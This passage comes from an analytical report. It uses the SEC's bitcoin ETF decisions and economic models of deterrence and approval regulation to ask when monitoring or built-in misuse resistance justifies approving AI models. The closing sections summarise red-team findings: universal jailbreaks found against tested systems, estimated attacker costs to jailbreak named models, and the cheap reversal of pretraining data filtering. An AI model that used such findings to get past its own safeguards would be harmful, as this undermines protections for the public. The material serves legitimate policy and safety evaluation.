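On 29 August 2023, the court held that the refusal was arbitrary and capricious because the SEC had not adequately explained why it treated similar products differently. It vacated the refusal, and the case went back to the SEC. The court neither ordered the SEC to approve the fund nor found that bitcoin's market was safe.

The court also did not decide whether the SEC may require surveillance agreements. Grayscale had argued that the statute allows other ways to prevent fraud, and that the SEC had in effect added its own requirement. The court said in a footnote that it did not need to reach this argument. The full title of Jones Day's *Grayscale Scores Win Against the SEC* (2023) adds that the test "Remains Unaddressed". So the SEC could have kept requiring the agreements. Commissioner Mark Uyeda later wrote that the SEC could have responded to the ruling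 by dropping the test, by finding that both kinds of fund passed it, or by properly explaining why only one did.

### The 2024 approval

On 10 January 2024 the SEC approved eleven spot bitcoin funds, including Grayscale's, by a 3–2 vote, according to Proskauer's *SEC Approves Exchange Listing Applications for Spot Bitcoin ETPs*. The SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of Proposed Rule Changes* (2024) still denied that the CME was a market of significant size for spot bitcoin. The SEC instead relied on "other means" of preventing manipulation, which it had acknowledged as a route to approval since 2018 but had never accepted for a spot bitcoin fund.

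The CME does not watch spot trading, so it can detect manipulation there only if the manipulation also moves futures prices. The SEC reasoned that if spot and futures prices consistently move together, manipulation of the spot price will probably show up in futures prices. The listing exchanges can get the CME's data through their agreement with it, which should help them detect such manipulation.

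The SEC started with a correlation study in the ARK 21Shares application, then ran a study of its own. It did not rely on the 99.9% figure, which came from a comment by the trading platform Coinbase and seemed to compare price levels once a day over only four months. Two prices that both climb for months will look closely correlated even if they are unrelated. If the SEC had made this criticism in 2022, the court would have had less reason to rely on the number.

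The SEC's own study used price changes, which are less prone to this problem. It compared those on the CME with those on two spot platforms, Coinbase and Kraken, from March 2021 to October 2023. The table gives the lower of the two platforms' results.

| Interval between prices | Correlation over the whole period | Lowest correlation in any three months |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 98.4% | 95.0% |
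| Five minutes | 94.2% | 84.0% |
| One minute | 76.9% | 67.9% |

Squaring the correlation between two prices gives the share of the variation in one that a straight-line relationship with the other explains. That share is about 97% at hourly intervals but 59% at one-minute intervals, where it fell to 46% in the worst three months. Part of the drop between hourly and one-minute intervals probably comes from timing, because the SEC used the last trade in each minute, and the last trades on two markets can be many seconds apart. Still, the figures are much less reassuring about a two-minute scheme than an afternoon-long one.

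In 2024 the SEC warned that the correlations it found between spot and futures prices did not show causation or which market moved first. It still concluded that manipulation of spot prices "would likely similarly impact" futures prices. In 2022 it had told Grayscale that a correlation could not establish this. The 2024 data were better but were the same kind of evidence, and the SEC still had no study of how futures had responded to known cases of spot manipulation.

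Under its new reasoning, the SEC also required less of surveillance. The old test required that a manipulator would probably have to trade on the CME, which would then have a record of the trades and the customer. Now it was enough for the manipulation to affect CME prices. If other traders carry a false price from the spot market into futures, the CME will have records of those traders rather than the manipulator. An investigator would learn that something had happened, and roughly when, but would have to get the manipulator's name from a spot platform that might be abroad and might not respond.

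Uyeda voted for the approval but disliked the reasoning. In *Statement Regarding the Commission's Approval of Proposed Rule Changes*, he complained that the "other means" looked identical to the old standard, without the need to show that the futures market was significant. ARK had submitted its correlations to prove that the CME was significant. Applicants had spent years trying to pass one test when the SEC was prepared to approve them under an easier one it had never described. Grayscale had earlier called the alternative route "illusory", according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Issues Omnibus Approval for Spot Bitcoin Exchange-Traded Products* (2024). Uyeda suggested that a sceptic might think the court had forced the SEC to approve the funds. The timing makes that plausible, although the SEC said it was approving them on their own merits.

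### Crenshaw's dissent

Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw thought the SEC should have refused again. In *Statement Dissenting from Approval of Proposed Rule Changes*, she agreed that an agency must treat like cases alike but denied that these cases were alike. Like the SEC's lawyers, she pointed to the difference in supervision between the CME and the spot platforms.

Her best argument against the correlations was that they fell as the intervals got shorter, and many manipulation schemes last only minutes, partly to avoid detection. Spot and futures prices may diverge during manipulation, which would make the CME's data least useful when investigators need it most.

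Crenshaw also doubted that Coinbase and Kraken could represent the whole market. The SEC had data from platforms that made it easy to get, and the others might behave differently. This is a serious problem for a study of manipulation, since a platform that tolerates manipulation has little reason to share its data. Crenshaw added that the SEC had not said how much correlation was enough. The correlation also might not last, because the new funds could make spot trading grow until it was much larger than the futures market.

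Even perfect detection would not have satisfied her, because she also asked what the SEC could do if the CME's data revealed manipulation on an overseas platform. The order has no good answer. It explains how an exchange might notice manipulation but covers little about how anyone would stop a manipulator outside the reach of US law.

Her evidence that manipulation was common is more mixed. She cited an analysis of 29 crypto exchanges, which found that wash trading averaged 77.5% of volume on the unregulated ones, and another of 157 exchanges, which found that 51% of reported bitcoin trading was probably bogus. Like Bitwise's figure, these mostly concern volume rather than price. Testimony that the former head of the failed platform FTX may have tried to hold bitcoin below $20,000 is more relevant. So is an episode from the day before the approval, when someone took over an SEC social media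 account and falsely announced that the funds had been approved. The price of bitcoin then swung sharply. Trading records might show who profited from such a post, but not who wrote it.

The SEC reminded commenters with similar worries that it did not require a market to be immune from manipulation. Crenshaw replied that it did not apply a "bury our heads in the sand" standard either. Peirce, who usually disagreed with Crenshaw, had warned in 2018 that if the SEC examined bitcoin's market at length and then approved a fund, investors would think it had vouched for the market. Crenshaw expected the 2024 approval to have that effect.

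### The Coinbase agreements

In 2023 two of the listing exchanges, Nasdaq and BZX, said they expected to sign surveillance-sharing agreements with Coinbase that would give them certain data on spot bitcoin trades there. Supporters told the SEC that the agreements would settle its concerns about manipulation. Critics, including the advocacy group Better Markets, replied that Coinbase handled a small part of the world's bitcoin trading, was not registered with the SEC or the futures regulator, and could become a single point of failure. Lawyers for Grayscale argued that the SEC had no power to require such an agreement.

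Both exchanges removed the agreements from their final applications, and the SEC stated that the agreements were "not a basis for approval". The critics' concern about coverage was reasonable, because a manipulator could avoid Coinbase by trading on another platform. However, the CME's records may show a false price without showing who caused it, and data from a spot platform could have helped with that. The SEC used Coinbase's prices to argue that the CME would notice manipulation, but it did not count closer scrutiny of the trading behind those prices in favor of approval.

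### Fixed routes from 2025

For other commodity funds, the SEC replaced most of this case-by-case reasoning on 17 September 2025. Under the SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of Proposed Rule Changes* (2025), three exchanges can list a fund that holds commodities, including crypto assets, without asking the SEC first, as long as the fund meets "generic" standards. This uses the procedure for new products that the SEC created in 1998. Each commodity in the fund has to qualify by at least one of these routes:

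- It trades on a market that belongs to the Intermarket Surveillance Group, and the listing exchange can get information about that trading.
- Futures on it have been available for at least six months on a regulated US futures exchange that has a comprehensive surveillance-sharing agreement with the listing exchange.
- An exchange-traded fund with at least 40% of its net asset value exposed to the commodity already trades on a national securities exchange.

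Funds that promise a multiple or the inverse of the commodity's return do not qualify. An exchange can still apply individually for a product that falls outside the standards.

The futures-based route still requires a surveillance agreement but drops nearly everything else the SEC and its applicants had disputed. The exchange doesn't have to show that a manipulator would use the futures market, that the fund would not dominate that market, or that spot and futures prices move together. Bitcoin futures would already have met the age requirement when the SEC rejected the Winklevoss fund.

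The route based on an existing fund contains no surveillance requirement of its own and applies only when the new product is first listed, whereas the other two apply for as long as the product trades. If a futures exchange stopped sharing data, a fund that had relied on the data-sharing agreement would no longer meet that standard, but a fund listed because a similar one already existed would not have to meet it.

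Goodwin's *Crypto and Commodity-Based ETPs Poised to Boom* (2025) concludes that the SEC has effectively given up the mechanism it long used to block crypto funds, for those funds that qualify. Vedder Price's *SEC Approves Generic Listing Standards for Commodity-Based ETPs* (2025) notes that exchanges must still maintain surveillance procedures for a fund's shares and consider suspending or delisting the fund in some circumstances. This arrangement is much closer to Peirce's view of the law, in which the SEC checks the exchange's rules and investors judge the merits of the asset.

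There is little evidence on how well the surveillance has worked since January 2024. The approval order and the statements for and against it all came out before the funds began trading, so they cannot show whether anyone has manipulated the funds or whether the CME's data helped to catch manipulators. An absence of public cases would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that surveillance deters manipulators, that few people try, or that nobody notices. Better evidence would come from the test that the SEC set for Grayscale in 2022, which was to check whether futures prices reacted to known episodes of spot manipulation. That test would not require data from the new funds.

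### What carries over to AI models

An AI regulator would work under different laws, but it could easily repeat the SEC's mistake with Grayscale. Suppose two companies host models of similar ability, keep the same logs and use similar classifiers. If the regulator approves one because its developer can detect misuse and refuses the other, it should be able to name a difference that affects detection. Publishing a model's weights would be such a difference, since the developer would lose the logs. If the regulator cited a company's age or reputation, it would need to explain how that affects detection. Treating the models consistently would not make either one safe, though, and a regulator can also be consistent by refusing both, as the SEC could have done with the two kinds of bitcoin fund.

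The regulator should also state its test before companies apply. Bitcoin applicants learned what standard they had to meet only when the SEC announced that they had met it, and even then the standard had no threshold. An AI developer that knows which customers it must identify and how quickly it must report misuse can build its systems to meet those requirements. However, the 2025 standards show that a clear test can measure the wrong thing. Whether a futures contract has traded for six months is easy to check, but it is weak evidence of whether the futures exchange would detect a manipulator.

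Finally, the regulator needs reason to believe that monitoring would detect the misuse it is worried about. The SEC's 2024 argument depended on arbitrage, which carries the effects of a hidden trade into a monitored market. No similar mechanism links AI models. If a person writes malicious code at home with a downloaded model, the logs of a company that hosts a different model don't change. A developer therefore can't rely on the monitoring of a different system, as the bitcoin funds did, and would have to show that the misuse is likely to pass through its own servers.

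## When is the ability to detect misuse a good reason to approve a product?

Detecting misuse can reduce harm in two ways. People who expect to get caught may not try, and the developer or the regulator may be able to stop an attempt before the damage grows. Economists have worked out when each is likely to succeed.

### Deterring people who might get caught

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated crime as an ordinary choice. (He is not the Becker who wrote the SEC's 1994 letter.) A person commits an offence if it offers them more than they could get by spending their time and money on something else. Let *g* be the gain from the offence compared with that alternative, *p* the probability of conviction, and *s* the sanction, converted into money. The offender has the gain either way but also suffers the sanction with probability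 *p*. If they care only about the average outcome, they expect to come out ahead by *g* − *ps*, so the offence is not worth committing when

*g* < *ps*.

Sanctions are limited because courts cannot take more money than an offender has and prison terms end. If the largest possible sanction is *S*, deterrence requires *p* to exceed *g*/*S*. Suppose an attack would earn $200,000, and the worst punishment a court could impose is as bad as losing $1 million. Then *g*/*S* is 20%. With a 15% chance of conviction, the expected punishment is at most $150,000, so the attacker still comes out at least $50,000 ahead on average. With a 25% chance, the worst punishment would leave the attacker $50,000 behind on average.

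The detection rate needed to deter misuse differs between offenders. A 10% chance of conviction would deter someone who stood to gain $50,000 but not someone who stood to gain $200,000, so weak monitoring may discourage petty fraud but not the most lucrative attacks. No detection rate would deter an attacker who could gain $200,000 and had only $150,000 to lose.

Becker's *p*, the chance of conviction, is also much lower than the rate at which a classifier flags misuse. If the classifier flags half of all attacks, investigators identify the people behind half of those, and courts convict four-fifths of the people identified, *p* is 20%. But in the formula, a convicted attacker keeps the gain. If the developer detects the attack early enough to prevent the gain, the threshold falls to *g*/(*g* + *S*), or about 17% in this example.

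Becker concluded that if offenders care only about their average loss, a government can save money by catching very few of them and punishing those few severely, which seems to count against monitoring. Police and courts cost money, while a fine only moves money from one person to another, and a 1% chance of losing $20 million should deter as well as a 20% chance of losing $1 million. But this works only if offenders have $20 million to lose, and Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are harsh.

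Real offenders may not respond only to the average punishment either. Judges in Becker's time commonly said that the certainty of punishment mattered more than its severity, and early studies of seven felonies in the United States mostly supported them. In his model, this means offenders like risk and would rather face a small chance of a severe punishment than a large chance of a moderate one. If people who misuse AI are similar, better detection would deter them more than longer sentences would, but data on burglars and car thieves from the 1960s is weak evidence of how they would behave.

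Deterrence also depends on what the attacker believes. Even excellent monitoring won't deter attackers who haven't heard of it, and those who expect to die in the attack, or whose government will protect them, may not fear any sanction.

### Suing later or regulating first

A government could let companies release products without prior approval and make them pay for any harm. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four things that determine which approach is better: whether companies or the regulator know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm it causes, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

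A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turns these ideas into mathematics. A company spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident. The accident would do harm *h*, the company has assets *y*, and victims sue with probability *q*. A company that faces only liability chooses *x* to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × (*h* or *y*, whichever is smaller).

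The company acts as if the harm were smaller than it is. If an accident would do $100 million of damage, the company has only $10 million, and there is a 50% chance of a lawsuit, the company takes as much care as it would to prevent $5 million of damage.

A regulator can instead require a level of care before the company starts. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot tell which companies are the most dangerous, so it sets one standard that suits the average company. This is too strict for safe companies and too lax for dangerous ones. Even so, regulation does better than liability if companies are unlikely to face lawsuits, if they have few assets compared with the harm they could do, or if they all pose roughly the same risk.

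Shavell's model describes careless companies rather than people who intend harm, so it fits an AI developer better than an attacker. For a developer, usage records raise *q*, because victims can use them to trace an attack to a particular model and find out what the developer knew. This makes liability more effective, which weakens one of the arguments for requiring approval in advance. But records don't raise *y*. If a model could help someone do billions of dollars of damage and its developer has only a few million, the developer will take too little care however good its logs are.

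Records can also strengthen a lawsuit against the company, as in British Columbia's case against OpenAI. This gives a regulator a reason to make them a condition of approval rather than let the company decide whether to keep them.

Shavell finds that it is best to combine a regulatory standard with liability when the threat of a lawsuit is weaker than it should be, but not too weak. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because liability pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed the standard. If companies almost never face lawsuits or have almost nothing to lose, liability adds nothing to the standard.

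### Approving a product and withdrawing it later

A regulator can also approve a product and later withdraw the approval. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study cases in which the regulator gets better information about an activity only after it has started, when undoing it is costly. They ask when the regulator should commit in advance not to reconsider. The case for approving a product and then monitoring it depends heavily on reversal being inexpensive, since a regulator might otherwise do better to make that commitment.

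*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a product that may be good or bad for society. Before launch, the company runs tests, which cost money. After launch, information arrives without extra spending, but a bad product does harm for as long as it stays on the market. The best policy has three cutoffs for the regulator's confidence that the product is good: one below which it rejects the product, one at which it approves it, and one at which it withdraws a product already on sale.

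The cutoff for withdrawal lies between those for rejection and approval. Suppose the regulator rejects a product at 20% confidence, withdraws at 40% and approves at 80%. If it was 60% sure about a new product, it would ask for more tests, but it would leave the same product on the market if people were already using it. Withdrawal is permanent in this model, so the regulator would lose both the product's benefits and the chance to learn more about it. A regulator that approves a product because it can withdraw it later should therefore expect to tolerate some bad news before doing so.

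The company in the model earns the same profit whether its product is good or bad, so without regulation it would launch immediately and never withdraw the product. Henry and colleagues show that under the threat of withdrawal, the company always does at least some testing before launch, however expensive testing is, because a product launched on weak evidence may soon have to leave the market.

Henry and colleagues also argue for leniency when a product brings large benefits that its maker cannot turn into profit, as a vaccine does, because strict rules would discourage companies from testing such products at all. One could make the same argument for an AI model that finds flaws in widely used software. But the result assumes that harm accumulates with time on the market. If the harm arrives as a single event, they note, the threat of liability no longer gives the company a reason to withdraw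 the product, because the damage is already done, and the regulator has to force it to.

In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) consider a regulator that can act only after a product is on the market. It can investigate, impose fines if it finds proof of harm, or try to ban the product without proof, although politicians or courts may block such a ban. They conclude that if the expected harm is large, this regulator needs the highest possible fines, enough resources to investigate, and the power to ban without proof.

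The same powers also take away the company's own reason to look for harm. If the regulator would otherwise allow the product, a company that finds harm is fined. If the regulator would otherwise ban the product, the company can avert the ban by finding and disclosing the harm, but the maximum fine then takes all the profit. Figueroa and colleagues find that to give companies a reason to investigate, the rules have to differ from what would be best after launch, for example by limiting fines when the expected harm is large.

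Under a monitoring condition, the developer does most of the monitoring. If each report of misuse brings it closer to losing its approval, it will be tempted to look less carefully. The regulator could be more lenient with developers that report misuse promptly than with those that don't report it before it is discovered some other way. It could also check how carefully developers are looking, for example by having testers pose as attackers and seeing whether the developer reports them.

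### A product on the market for twelve months

An example shows how much monitoring can be worth. Suppose a product brings benefits of $10 million a month for a year. It has a 90% chance of doing no harm and a 10% chance of causing $150 million of harm a month. Refusing approval has a value of zero.

Without monitoring, the product brings benefits of 120 over the year and expected harm of 180 (10% of 12 × 150), so the regulator should refuse to approve it.

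Now suppose that in the bad case, somebody finds the harm and the regulator withdraws the product after two months. The expected benefit falls slightly, to 110, because the product has a 10% chance of losing ten months of use. The expected harm falls much more, to 10% of 2 × 150, or 30, so approval is now worth 80.

| What happens in the bad case | Expected value of approval |
|---|---|
| Nobody detects the harm | −60 |
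| The regulator withdraws the product after two months | +80 |
| Somebody detects the harm, but nobody can withdraw the product | −60 |
| The product does a single harm of 2,000 in the first month, and the regulator withdraws it after two months | −90 |

The table shows that monitoring justifies approval here only if detection is fast, the regulator can withdraw the product in practice, and harm builds up gradually.

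Each extra month before withdrawal lowers the expected value of approval by 14, so approval is worthwhile only if the regulator withdraws the product within a little under eight months. That time is counted from when the harm begins, not from the first report. If a product takes six months to make people visibly ill, a regulator that takes two more months to withdraw it is too late.

**Power to withdraw.** Approval is worthwhile only if the regulator's attempt to withdraw the product after two months succeeds at least 43% of the time. That rate has to account for everything that could go wrong, including a failure to detect misuse. If monitoring catches 60% of bad products and the regulator withdraws 70% of those, only 42% leave the market, and approval is just short of worthwhile. A company that publishes an AI model's weights cannot take them back, so this case belongs in the third row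 of the table.

**Gradual harm.** When the harm is a single loss of 2,000 in the first month, monitoring followed by withdrawal is worth −90. Doing nothing is worth −80, because the harm has already happened and withdrawing the product only loses ten months of benefits. (This assumes that the harm would not happen again. If it might, withdrawal could still be worthwhile.)

Monitoring can still help with sudden harm if it deters people from trying or reveals their preparations. In the example, it would have to cut the chance of the 2,000 loss from 10% to under 6%. A developer seeking approval for a model that could contribute to a sudden disaster should therefore have evidence that monitoring will deter attackers or detect them while they are still preparing, not just identify them afterwards.

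The example also leaves out false alarms. If there were a 20% chance that the regulator would mistakenly withdraw a harmless product after two months, approval would be worth 62 instead of 80. When someone misuses a hosted AI model, the developer may be able to ban the attacker and keep serving everyone else, which is better than withdrawing the model. If a ban ended the harm after two months, approval would be worth 90.

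Testing before release is the main alternative. A perfect test that kept the product off the market for the first three months of the year would be worth 81, nearly the same as monitoring with withdrawal after two months. A quicker test would be better than monitoring, and a slower one worse. With the sudden loss of 2,000, the three-month test would still be worth 81.

### What approval depends on

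Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether a regulator could approve AI much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. They define approval regulation as required testing plus a veto, with the regulator using the test results to decide whether a company may continue. The veto gives companies a reason to test more thoroughly than they otherwise would. Drug companies also make most of their money from new products, so they want the regulator to think well of them when they next apply. AI developers that release new models every few months might feel the same pressure.

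Medicines suit this system for reasons that have little to do with the FDA's legal powers. A molecule stays the same after approval. Scientists know many of the ways a drug can go wrong, such as by damaging the liver, and can measure them with standard methods. Unapproved drugs are hard to sell on a large scale, partly because insurers won't pay for them.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet. A customer can retrain a model or build it into a larger system, so what people use may differ from what the regulator approved. Some possible harms have never happened, so it is hard to estimate their probability or know what to test for. Any licensing system also "depends upon institutions of detection", and AI has few of these. By comparison, US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

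The conditions can develop over time. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a 1906 law let the US government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but that the government could not veto most new drugs until the 1930s. That change followed particular crises. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft by Carpenter (2024), suggests that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules elsewhere, which would make it less risky for governments to experiment. But reversing a rule does not necessarily reverse the harm done under it, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst risks could create situations that are hard to escape.

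### Drugs that can harm a fetus

For most medicines, the FDA's monitoring after approval is much weaker than its testing before. It can ask for further studies and for reports of side effects, but Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do such studies. Henry and colleagues add that reporting of side effects is patchy and hard to draw reliable conclusions from. In some cases, such as that of the painkiller Vioxx, the company learned of harmful effects after approval and failed to pass on some of the evidence, so the FDA lacked the information it needed to use its power to act.

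Thalidomide is different because the FDA knew about the danger before approving it. Around 1960, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, where it was not on general sale. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, but only under a restricted distribution programme in which doctors, pharmacies and patients had to register. Women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests, and pharmacies could supply only four weeks of the drug at a time. *Thalidomide Use in the US* (Uhl et al., 2006) found only a handful of confirmed pregnancies among the thousands of women in the programme who could become pregnant.

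This is close to a monitoring condition, although its purpose was to prevent accidents rather than deliberate misuse. It supports the theory about the power to withdraw, since a pharmacy could refuse to hand over the next four weeks' supply. It also fits the theory about sudden harm, because even a single dose at the wrong time can injure a fetus, so detecting a pregnancy during treatment may be too late. The programme was most useful when it kept the drug from someone who was already pregnant or persuaded patients to use contraception. It is uncertain how much of the good result the programme caused, because many patients took thalidomide for a cancer that mostly affects older people.

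Isotretinoin, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, is a harder test because many of the people who take it are young women. In 2006 an earlier safety programme was replaced by a stricter one, iPLEDGE, which used a central database to check that a patient had a negative pregnancy test before a pharmacy dispensed each month's supply. *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure in an integrated health care system* (Shin et al., 2011) compared the two programmes using records from a large health system in California. The rate of fetal exposure was 3.11 per 1,000 courses of treatment under the old programme and 2.67 under iPLEDGE, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

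National reports look more favourable to the programme. *US Food and Drug Administration Reports of Pregnancy and Pregnancy-Related Adverse Events Associated With Isotretinoin* (Tkachenko et al., 2019) found that reported pregnancies peaked at 768 in 2006 and ranged from 218 to 310 a year from 2011 to 2017. But these are counts of reports, not rates. The new database may have increased reporting in 2006, and later changes in prescribing or reporting could explain some of the fall. The Californian figures are better evidence of the programme's effect, although they compare a strict programme with a looser one rather than with none.

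Better monitoring may therefore have achieved little here. Becker's formula helps to explain why, since a patient whose contraception fails has no illicit gain to give up and no sanction to fear. By the time a monthly test finds a pregnancy, the patient may have been taking the drug for weeks. The FDA kept isotretinoin on the market anyway. The three requirements alone do not settle whether to approve a product, because a regulator may decide that the product's benefits justify harm that monitoring fails to prevent.

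### Drones over crowds

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground aircraft but seldom does, according to Henry and colleagues. The case of the Boeing 737 MAX shows why that power is not enough when harm is sudden. Everyone knew about the first crash immediately, but the government grounded the plane only after a second crash.

The FAA's drone rules include something closer to a monitoring condition. Since 2021 the agency has allowed some routine flights over people, but a pilot may keep a drone over an open-air gathering, such as a concert, only if the drone complies with Remote ID. A compliant drone broadcasts its identity, its position and the location of its pilot or take-off point by radio. The rules also limit how badly a drone could injure someone if it fell.

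A drone can broadcast its Remote ID signal correctly and still go unnoticed if nobody is receiving it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Drones: Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024) that state and local police had limited knowledge of Remote ID and how to use it in investigations. It also found that the FAA had few resources to help them. The broadcast leaves out the owner's name, so police need the FAA's registration records to get it. The audit found that the FAA had no firm timetable for giving police a quick way to search those records.

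The FAA created a record of drone use before making sure that anyone could act on it. A drone falling into a crowd also causes harm suddenly rather than over months. Remote ID can help the police find the pilot of a drone circling a stadium if an officer with the right equipment is nearby, but once the drone falls, the record can only help identify the person responsible. For the most sudden harms, Remote ID therefore works mainly by deterrence.

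Even a small chance of being fined may be enough to deter careless pilots. The FAA can fine a drone pilot up to $75,000 for a violation, so someone who would gain $500 by filming a concert illegally should hold back if the chance of the full fine is more than about 0.7%. Even poorly trained police might achieve that rate. But somebody who wants to hurt the crowd is unlikely to care about a fine, and can fly a drone that broadcasts nothing.

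## Can an AI model be approved because it resists misuse by itself?

If a model resisted misuse well enough, a regulator could approve it without asking whether anyone monitors its users. The SEC allowed bitcoin funds to make a similar argument, but no applicant convinced it that bitcoin's market resisted manipulation. An AI developer can argue that its model lacks dangerous abilities, that the training data excluded dangerous knowledge, or that safeguards block harmful requests.

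### A model that lacks the ability

A model that cannot help an attacker needs no classifiers or logs. The developer can publish its weights, as long as nobody can easily add the missing ability. This argument still works for many models, but in 2025 it began to fail for frontier models, at least in biology. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each put stronger protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

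Failing to rule something out is weak evidence that it is true. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) has more direct evidence. The institute, a government body that tests frontier models, asked people without expertise to write instructions for a virology laboratory procedure. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have. Writing feasible instructions is a long way from carrying them out, although the institute also reports that novices have completed hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

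A low test score also shows a regulator only what a model can do with the testers' instructions and tools, and an attacker may have better ones a year later. When the institute gave one model better instructions and tools, its score on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, although the model itself hadn't changed.

By August 2026 Anthropic was no longer making this argument for its best models. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company says that its Claude Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon "significant uplift", meaning abilities they could not find anywhere else.

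### A model trained without the knowledge

A developer can try to keep a model ignorant of dangerous material by removing it from the training text. The best-known test of this is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from sensitive biology papers, about 8% of the main training data. A gentler version used a classifier late in training to keep harmless documents that the stricter filter would have removed. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

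The researchers then tested the models on harmless biology questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They revised the test first, because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers. On a version where the model rates each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

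The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the relevant science, more than ten times as much as models with earlier kinds of protection could withstand. Retraining on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the protections the researchers used for comparison.

Filtering removes knowledge from a model, but the model can still use knowledge that somebody supplies. The filtered models answered well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who already has the passage could read it, so the model adds little. This argument is reassuring about single facts, but less so about a model that can combine fifty papers. A company that hosts its model could use the same ability to serve verified users, by connecting the model to a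 library of sensitive material for them alone.

A bigger problem is that the filter is cheap to undo. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that someone with suitable data and the necessary skill could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. In their own experiment, they trained models on protein sequences instead of text, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

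Larger models are better at predicting what a mutation does to a protein. Filtering out viral proteins cut the gain from the smallest model to the largest to 36% of its usual size for viral proteins and left it at 99% for other proteins. But restoring the largest model's lost performance cost at most $79 in computing. The loss also varied a lot between virus families. In the largest model, retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that these predictions had got worse.

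So filtering can be far stronger than the alternatives and still be cheap to undo. It may stop a curious person with no training in machine learning, but $79 is trivial for anyone who can afford a laboratory. The cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become an obstacle for much larger ones. The $79 also excludes the work of finding the data, which is easy for proteins because most of the data is public. Governments could make filtering more durable by restricting access to the most sensitive data.

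Filtering would not work for a model meant to find vulnerabilities, because the skill that makes it useful also makes it dangerous. Bengio and colleagues see the same conflict in coding generally.

### Safeguards that block requests

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model in June 2026. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners with fewer safeguards, and Fable 5 went to the public with more. Because the underlying model still had dangerous abilities, the case for releasing Fable 5 widely depended heavily on its refusal training and classifiers.

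Government testers have found that such safeguards are improving but can still be broken. The AI Security Institute looks for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, and by December 2025 it had found one for every system it had tested. But the time an expert needed to get past the biological safeguards rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two leading models released six months apart.

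Protection was much weaker for other kinds of misuse and for open-weight models. More capable models were also not automatically better protected. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute thinks the developer's effort matters most.

A July 2026 comparison of four models supports this. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit research group FAR.AI used the same automated tests on each model to estimate what it would cost an attacker to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every field tested, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for under $300. The tests found no such jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI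 estimated that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,000.

Other tests of Fable 5 had similar results. More than 1,000 hours of testing before its launch found no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

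These are good results, but "none found" depends on how hard people looked. FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort, and it deliberately left some attacks out. A regulator can still use its estimate by comparing it with what an attacker stands to gain. A cost of $14,000 would deter most people who are merely curious, but not the attacker in the earlier example who expected to make $200,000, or a government with a weapons programme.

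### What a safety margin buys and costs

A classifier draws a line between requests it allows and requests it blocks. Anthropic deliberately places the line so that the classifier also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these requests the safety margin. The margin allows for the classifier's mistakes, since a request that only just gets through is unlikely to be dangerous. It also helps against jailbreaks, many of which unlock one specific behaviour. A user who gets slightly past the line usually ends up in the margin and gets a harmless answer.

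Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any of its earlier models. It thinks full robustness is probably impossible, so it expects people to find many minor jailbreaks and a few that unlock a particular harmful behaviour. It aims to make the serious ones hard to find, and to find and fix them before criminals can use them. It judged that the jailbreak Amazon researchers reported in June 2026 had only reached the safety margin.

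If that is how jailbreaks work, a regulator that has approved a model for its resistance should assess how serious each jailbreak is rather than reconsider the approval every time one is found. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to obtain. Someone other than the developer would need to check the scores, because a developer would prefer to find that a jailbreak was minor.

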